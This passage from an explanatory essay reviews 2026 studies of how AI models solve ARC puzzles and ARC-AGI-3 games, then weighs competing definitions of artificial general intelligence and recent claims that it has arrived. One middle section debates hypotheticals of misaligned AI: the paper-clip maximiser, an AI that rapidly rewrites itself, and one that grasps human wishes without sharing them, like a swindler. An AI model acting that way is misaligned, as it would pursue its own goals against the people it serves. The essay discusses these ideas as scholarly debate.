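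7.3% + 18.8% = 26.1%

This is slightly better than o3's 27.2% and Gemini's 27.6%, but worse than Claude's 18.6%. The extreme case is unlikely, because only 8.9% of the human rules that could be classified were unintended or incorrect. For people to do as badly as Claude, about 60% of the unclassified rules would have to be unintended or incorrect. The difference between people and o3 is therefore probably real, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percentage points. The evidence for a difference between people and Claude is weaker.

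Another problem is that people saw colours while the models read numbers. A person who saw only numbers might use numerical shortcuts too, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Their results with images help a little, because 30% of o3's right answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. But o3 could use Python to turn the pictures back into numbers, so even this comparison with people is not quite equal.

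The classifications are also somewhat noisy. When four annotators independently classified 192 rules, each pair agreed on an average of 84.8% of them. Rules that mention "non-zero" cells are easy to recognise as a model's work, so it would be hard to keep annotators from knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. The models' rules also varied between runs. Over three runs on 48 test grids, the overall proportions were stable, but each model's rule received the same label all three times on only 54% to 56% of the grids. The study therefore describes a model's general tendencies better than its approach to any one puzzle.

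A model may also state a rule it did not use. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid the model had drawn, whether or not the grid was correct, and found that it did in over 90% of cases. This is good evidence that the rule and the grid are connected, but it doesn't show which rule the model used, because different rules can produce the same grid, as in the middle-colour puzzle. Mitchell calls stated rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation.

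An unintended rule is not always a bad one. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's unintended rule was to delete magenta cells next to any black area connected to the edge of the grid. This is a reasonable way to define "outside" and would work for containers of many shapes, though it would leave the centre of a thick magenta object in place. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude's unintended rule would generalise much less well. It identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which worked on the examples but would fail on many similar stacks.

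Changing a feature that should not matter is a better test of generalisation, as Lewis and Mitchell did with their made-up alphabets. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with symbols such as "!" and "?". In two runs, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% with digits but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, its scores fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. A language model might find strings of punctuation harder to process for other reasons, but the result suggests some of GPT-5.2's accuracy depends on the usual encoding.

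People take shortcuts on ARC puzzles too. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied 6,261 distinct wrong answers from people and 4,166 from reasoning models. For each one, they had a language model make small edits to a program that solved the puzzle, and kept any version that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. They found such a version for about half of the errors in each group.

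The programs that matched human errors were usually simpler than the correct program, and about a fifth of these errors matched a program that worked on only some of the examples. In one puzzle, choosing the rightmost object instead of the least common one works on the first two examples but fails on the third. LeGris and colleagues found the same tendencies in the models. Their method does not depend on stated rules, though several programs often fit the same answer. Their study covers only wrong answers, so it does not contradict the finding about right ones. It shows that people as well as machines settle for rules that only partly fit.

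### Newer puzzles and newer models

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are old models by late 2026, and ConceptARC has been public since 2023. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested only models with downloadable weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC and 63.5% on the new puzzles. The researchers judged the new puzzles to be no harder, and they suspect that some recent models saw the old ones in training. Human scores on both sets would make that judgement easier to check.

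Qwen solved at least one of the ten test grids on 93% of the new puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. A solver that knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so occasional mistakes of this kind cannot explain Qwen's result.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for evidence of Qwen's method in its internal activity. They measured how often two puzzles of the same kind had more similar internal representations than two puzzles of different kinds, where chance is 50%. At the layer where the pattern was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that shared an action, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% for puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts. Qwen seems to organise puzzles more by what to do than by ideas such as "inside and outside". This evidence does not rely on stated rules, but it is a correlation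 and does not show that Qwen uses this structure to find its answers. Grouping puzzles by action may also be sensible, since the solver has to carry out the action.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models can use the same rule in several ways. In separate conversations, a model has to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 63% and 89% in the standard format, but passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

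The ranking of the models changed too. Kimi K2.5 had a lower standard score than MiniMax M2.5 (63.4% against 72.9%), but it passed all five tests nearly twice as often (38.6% against 20.6%).

Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time. To separate this effect from a narrow grasp of the rule, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given the same test five times. Without the test of inventing a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. In this comparison, most of the failures look like general unreliability, which repeating a single test would also reveal.

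*PotARCin* also reports that models "frequently contradict their own formalized rule". When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its wrong answer matched its own program only 21.1% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, but the result does show that models can write down a rule correctly and still misapply it. The researchers mostly used low reasoning effort. They also had no formal human baseline, so it is not known how many people would pass all five tests.

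Accuracy on the newer versions of ARC has risen quickly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by November, again with an adapted setup.

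Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference between setups to the surrounding software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) treats the standard setup as a handicap, since an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI's reading is more convincing, despite its obvious interest in the higher number. The two settings do not tell the model the rules of any game, and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The low scores seem to have been a failure of performance more than of competence.

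The shortcuts in the ConceptARC study cannot easily explain these results, because a player with a wrong theory of a game will soon make moves that fail. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote out the mechanics of the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. This general observation is evidence about method as well as accuracy. However, ARC Prize did not classify the rules one by one, as Beger and colleagues did, so it is unclear how often the model's rules matched those the designers intended.

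## What "general intelligence" means, and whether AI has it

People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI with abilities as broad as a human's, but they do not agree on which abilities count or how to test them. For example, on 3 September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra had come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." ARC Prize, which had run the test, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, according to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.

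Mitchell (2024) described this confusion in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay in *Science*. She argued that many AI developers picture intelligence very differently from people who study human and animal minds, and that companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would be like.

### Where the term came from

The founders of AI wanted machines with the general intelligence of a person. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke ...".

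Researchers instead produced narrow programs, such as speech recognition that can transcribe a sentence but not reply to it. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Mitchell explains that the term "AGI" caught on among computer scientists who disliked this narrowing, typified by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, credits it to his former colleague Shane Legg. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997.

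Definitions of AGI then narrowed to "cognitive" tasks, because chess had turned out to be much easier for machines than folding laundry. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mitchell points out that the word "most" allows this definition to exclude physical work.

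### Intelligence as the pursuit of a goal

AI researchers often think of intelligence as an individual agent's success in pursuing a goal or reward. Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula in 2007:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more.

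The result depends on the programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the market, and agent B earns the reverse. In a language that describes the maze in 1 bit and the market in 3, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 ≈ 0.46 and B scores about 0.16. In a language that reverses the lengths, B wins by the same margin. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that the right choice of language can make any program optimal. Even this abstract definition requires someone to decide which problems matter most.

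Mitchell connects the view of intelligence as goal-seeking to some dramatic forecasts. If intelligence is optimisation, an AGI might optimise its own software and soon become, in one prediction she quotes, "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are". It might also pursue a badly chosen goal with great skill. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make paper clips turns the whole world into them.

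By contrast, Mitchell writes, most cognitive scientists see biological intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly suited to a particular evolutionary niche, rather than a quantity on a single scale. Human thought draws on physical and emotional experience. People achieve their goals largely by understanding, working with and learning from others, and those goals change with their needs and culture.

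One of her claims is open to challenge. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) argues that psychometrics, the study of mental testing, has a definition of general intelligence, which AI researchers have largely ignored. Psychologists derive it from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But this is a pattern among people, so a machine that scores high on one test may not do well on the rest.

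Two of her replies to the forecasts are also weaker than her general point. She argues that greater intelligence improves insight into other people's intentions, so a superintelligent machine should not misunderstand its instructions as badly as the paper-clip maker. But a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, as a swindler does. She also doubts that an AI could easily raise its own intelligence by rewriting its software, since people cannot easily re-engineer their brains. But programmers can copy a program, change it and test the result, which nobody can do with a brain. Her argument is stronger against a sudden leap in intelligence than against steady improvement.

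The essay concludes that long-term scientific study, not lawsuits or media debates, will settle what AGI means and what it will lead to. Intuition has been a poor guide, since experts once thought that chess, translation and conversation would each require human-level general intelligence. Science can settle whether a machine that improves itself will hit limits, but not whether a machine that proves theorems and cannot fix a sink should be called general, because that depends on what people want the word to mean.

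### A reply from within AGI research

Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University, translated the essay into Chinese and published a reply on 23 March 2024. He agreed that the field lacked a clear definition and needed a theory of intelligence, but objected that Mitchell had relied on famous companies and researchers and had overlooked people who had worked on AGI for decades.

In that tradition, Xu wrote, "general" means not tied to a particular domain, and AGI is not the same as superintelligence. An AGI would have many goals, learned from its surroundings and sometimes in conflict, and limited resources for pursuing them. He concluded that the paper-clip story does not apply to AGI. This is true of AGI as he defines it, but someone could still build a powerful system with one fixed goal, and whether that system is dangerous does not depend on whether it is called AGI.

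Xu also argued that a system with a body can be general-purpose. A robot may learn about kitchens through its own arms and cameras, yet use a method of learning that would work equally well in a garden. This is a good answer to the claim that embodied intelligence must be narrow, but a weaker answer to Mitchell. Xu reads her as saying that machines cannot be intelligent, while her essay reports only that many researchers doubt that intelligence can exist without a body.

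She made her own view clearer in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview with Riley (2026). She called herself "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body, though she thinks a body makes learning more efficient. She agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that people are often not very general either, and said that human generality comes more from "our social embedding" than from individual minds. Her essay *Jagged Intelligence*, published that year in The Yale Review, gives bodies, curiosity and caring about consequences a larger role in explaining why language models fail in ways people don't. The two positions are compatible if these things explain human intelligence but aren't necessary for every kind of intelligence.

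If she is right about social embedding, it may be a mistake to compare one model with one person. A person working alone still uses language, arithmetic and books that other people produced. A language model has absorbed much of the same material, which may be why it can seem so general. *Jagged Intelligence* discusses the view that such models are a cultural technology, more like a library or a market than an individual mind, which would make it a little odd to ask whether a model is as intelligent as a person.

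### Three kinds of definition

OpenAI's charter sets an economic standard for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a standard based on tests, under which AGI should match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition built from a century of mental testing, and scores each out of 10.

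| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. If those three subjects counted for 60% of the total instead of 30%, its score would rise from 57 to 74. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to form a lasting memory.

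They also take some of Mitchell's earlier concerns into account. Their definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they advise evaluators to reword questions in case a model has trained on them. But they still borrow tests designed for people and add up the results to get one number. Mitchell's objections to both practices apply, although a detailed profile addresses much of her complaint about a single scale.

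Her emphasis on society also makes it harder to decide whether a model's tools should count toward its intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. But people look things up all the time, and Mitchell counts libraries among the things that have raised humanity's effective intelligence. Whether to count the search tool as part of the system depends on what the evaluator chooses to measure.

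The remaining kind of definition concerns adaptation. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, defines AGI as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain principles that are still in dispute. An open environment can change in ways that past experience doesn't prepare the system for. Adapting means that the system's internal state changes and its performance tends to improve. A calculator doesn't meet this definition because it never learns. Xu also concludes that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training but not afterwards, when their internal settings are fixed.

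These three imaginary systems show how much the definitions differ:

| System | Economic | Test-based | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does most paid work better than people, but learns nothing after training | Yes | No | No |
| Matches an educated adult in all ten abilities, but has no professional expertise | No | Yes | Probably |
| Knows little at first, but slowly learns to cope with any new environment | No | No | Yes |

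Two people could agree on everything these systems can do and still disagree about which of them is AGI.

Adaptation is the closest of the three to what Mitchell looks for when she changes a puzzle. Her main difficulty with it, as with the unit distance result, is knowing what is new to a model trained on nearly everything. The unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 reduce this problem. A model with fixed settings still isn't adapting on a strict reading of Xu's account, but it is on a looser one, because its stored reasoning changes and its play improves. Even then, a small game with a hidden goal is very different from an open environment.

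### Tasks and jobs

Mitchell objects to the economic definition because she thinks work is more than a set of tasks. In her July 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, she borrowed the philosopher Shannon Vallor's phrase "tyranny of tasks". AI researchers divide the world into tasks, such as summarising an article or answering a bar exam question, and then assume that a system that can do a job's tasks can do the job. She called this "almost like a fallacy", because real work is open-ended and doesn't come as a series of well-defined problems.

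Her example was radiology. As she recalled it, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, because AI would take the jobs within five years. Ten years later, she said, there was a shortage of radiologists, even though AI beat doctors on benchmarks. She gave no figures for the shortage.

A shortage of radiologists counts against a forecast that the jobs would disappear, but it is weaker evidence about what AI can do. Mitchell wondered whether Hinton's warning had helped to cause the shortage, presumably by putting people off the profession. The number of jobs also depends on demand. Suppose reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI takes over all of it. The same staff could then do about 1.67 times as much work (1/0.6). Hospitals would need fewer radiologists if demand rose by less than two-thirds, and more if it rose by more than that. So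 a profession can grow even after AI takes over one of its tasks completely, or shrink even though AI can't do the whole job.

Newer evidence on AI at work is mixed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work.

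This pattern fits Mitchell's warning that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, just as Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not. But the comparison with chess has a serious weakness, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Astra can also operate a computer and do much of the professional work in these tests. The percentages don't measure how much of a job Astra can do, and without human scores it is hard to say how far Astra is from an ordinary employee. The tests also consist of tasks rather than a whole job, so even a score of 100% would not fully answer Mitchell. To answer her fully, researchers would have to give a system a real job for months and see how much of the work other people had to finish or correct.

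Economic data cannot yet replace such a trial. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The estimate dates from 2025, before the models that prompted the latest claims. A low figure could also reflect companies' slow adoption of AI rather than a lack of ability in the models.

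### The case that AGI has arrived

The fullest argument that AGI already exists appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, written by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. Their specialties include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, "by reasonable standards", some artificial systems are now generally intelligent.

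They start from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that AGI need not be perfect or universal, since no person is always right or has mastered every field. It also need not work like a human brain or be superintelligent. They require only breadth across many fields and depth within them.

Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest level is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next level is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models had reached the first two levels. They argue that people credit each other with general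 intelligence on much weaker evidence, so demanding more from a machine is a double standard.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin answers that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in one case and poor evidence in another. He imagines a table that lists every possible typed conversation with a suitable reply. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin is right that intelligence cannot be defined by behaviour alone, and Mitchell relies on a similar idea when she insists on finding out how a system reached its answers. But when he goes on to say that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, he assumes that language models are unintelligent, which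 is the question in dispute.

There is some evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, though, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings. This difference has practical consequences, but it disqualifies the models from general intelligence only if the term includes knowing when one is unsure.

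Other objections concern the definition itself. Another philosopher, Daniel Story, notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human abilities but then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred. Chen and colleagues point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, yet was no less intelligent. His example shows that a person can think brilliantly with very little movement, but not that a mind could develop without ever having had a body. Mitchell is undecided on that harder question.

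The disagreement over world models is similar. Mitchell told Riley that making sense of the world and dealing with novelty require something like a world model, and that she doesn't think language models have this capacity yet. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can predict how things would turn out under other conditions. By their standard, a model that can predict what happens when a glass falls on a cushion instead of a stone floor has a world model, at least for glasses. Experiments can measure how reliably models make such predictions in unfamiliar situations, but they can't settle whether "world model" should mean more than reliable prediction.

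### Moving goalposts

Defenders of AI often complain that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites Douglas Hofstadter, Mitchell's former supervisor, who argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine acquires it. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, the result hardly made the news.

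Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations and that recent claims depend on replacing this with success on benchmarks. Both complaints are partly right. The standard became easier when definitions dropped physical work, which Minsky had included, and harder when people stopped accepting the Turing test.

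It can be fair to change a test. If a program wins at chess but can do nothing else, it is sensible to conclude that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. The fair way to change a test is to say in advance what would count as success. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did this by listing ten very different tasks and specifying that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

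### The September 2026 declarations

Three days after Brockman's remark, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration that year. Nvidia profits from demand for AI. Brockman was more tentative, suggesting that people might one day look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and adding that he thought "we're there". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history, like saying that the smartphone era has begun, rather than a report that Astra had passed a test.

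AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It compared Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed and noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra had not been tested on several of the proposed abilities. AGI Society also cautioned against crediting one model with the achievements of another. A stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalised and verified it.

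Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an extremely vague term, according to 吴. The vagueness matters commercially because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI declares it has reached AGI. Since October 2025, their agreement has required an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration. Under the charter's definition, the panel would need evidence about most economically valuable work, which neither ARC-AGI-3 nor a mathematical proof can provide.
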